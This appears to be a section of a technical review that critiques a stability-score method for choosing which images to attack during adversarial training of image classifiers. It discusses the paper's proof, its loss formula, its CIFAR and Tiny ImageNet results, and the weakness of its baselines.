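### Attacking only the least stable images

The second method estimates smoothness to decide which images to attack during training. PGD takes up most of the computing time in adversarial training, so several methods attack only part of each batch, usually the images with a high loss or a small margin. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that these measures describe the network only at the image itself. They prove that a network can have an arbitrarily large margin and small loss at a point while its local Lipschitz constant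 there is arbitrarily high.

The proof uses a linear example in which one logit is A − nt and the other is zero, where t is the distance moved. A large A gives a large margin at t = 0, and a large n gives a large Lipschitz constant. The example shows that the margin and the Lipschitz constant are independent, but it doesn't show that the point is vulnerable, because the prediction changes only at t = A/n.

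Their method scores each image by comparing it with a randomly altered copy T(x), which may be flipped, shifted, distorted or partly erased:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta}$$

The constant η prevents division by zero. In each batch, the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores form a set A. The method attacks these with PGD and trains on the other images, in C, without an attack:

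$$\mathcal L=\frac1B\Big[\sum_{i\in A}\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)+\lambda\sum_{j\in C}\ell(f(x_j),y_j)\Big]$$

where B is the batch size. Multiplying all the logits by ten would leave the ranking practically unchanged, so the scale of the logits isn't a problem here.

The table gives results for ResNet-18s under 50-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, averaged over three runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

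| Images attacked in training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | CIFAR-100 robust (%) | Tiny ImageNet robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.87 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| 20%, at random | 71.44 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| 20%, by loss | 44.66 | 29.52 | 13.21 | 7.72 |
| 20%, by margin | 73.56 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| 20%, by stability score | 74.40 | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

Choosing images by their stability score gave higher robust accuracy than attacking every image, and took less than half the training time on CIFAR-100 (16 minutes instead of 37). MNIST was an exception, where attacking every image was slightly better, at 93.86% against 93.52%. On CIFAR-10, choosing by stability score beat random selection by 6.5 points. Both methods attack the same number of images, which suggests that the choice of images matters.

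The baselines are weak, however. Full adversarial training reached only 36.09% accuracy under attack here, while Rice and colleagues got 53.1% with the same architecture and early stopping, though against an attack with fewer steps. Even ordinary training gave only 83.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Asante and colleagues analyse networks saved at epochs 8, 12 and 16, so training may have been short. Attacking fewer images could help while a network is still learning the task but lose its advantage in a longer run.

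The score also probably doesn't measure local smoothness. Asante and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant if the altered image lies inside the ball. At a radius of 8/255, no pixel may change by more than 0.031, but flipping a photograph or erasing part of it usually changes many pixels by far more. The score therefore mostly describes how the network responds to large alterations, and it could be low even when the network's output changes sharply near the original image.

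On CIFAR-10 the median score rose from 0.179 at epoch 8 to 0.239 at epoch 16, so the network became more sensitive to these alterations during training. Asante and colleagues don't compare the scores or local Lipschitz constants of networks trained with different methods. Clean and robust test accuracy improved over weak baselines, but there is no evidence in their results that greater smoothness caused the improvement.
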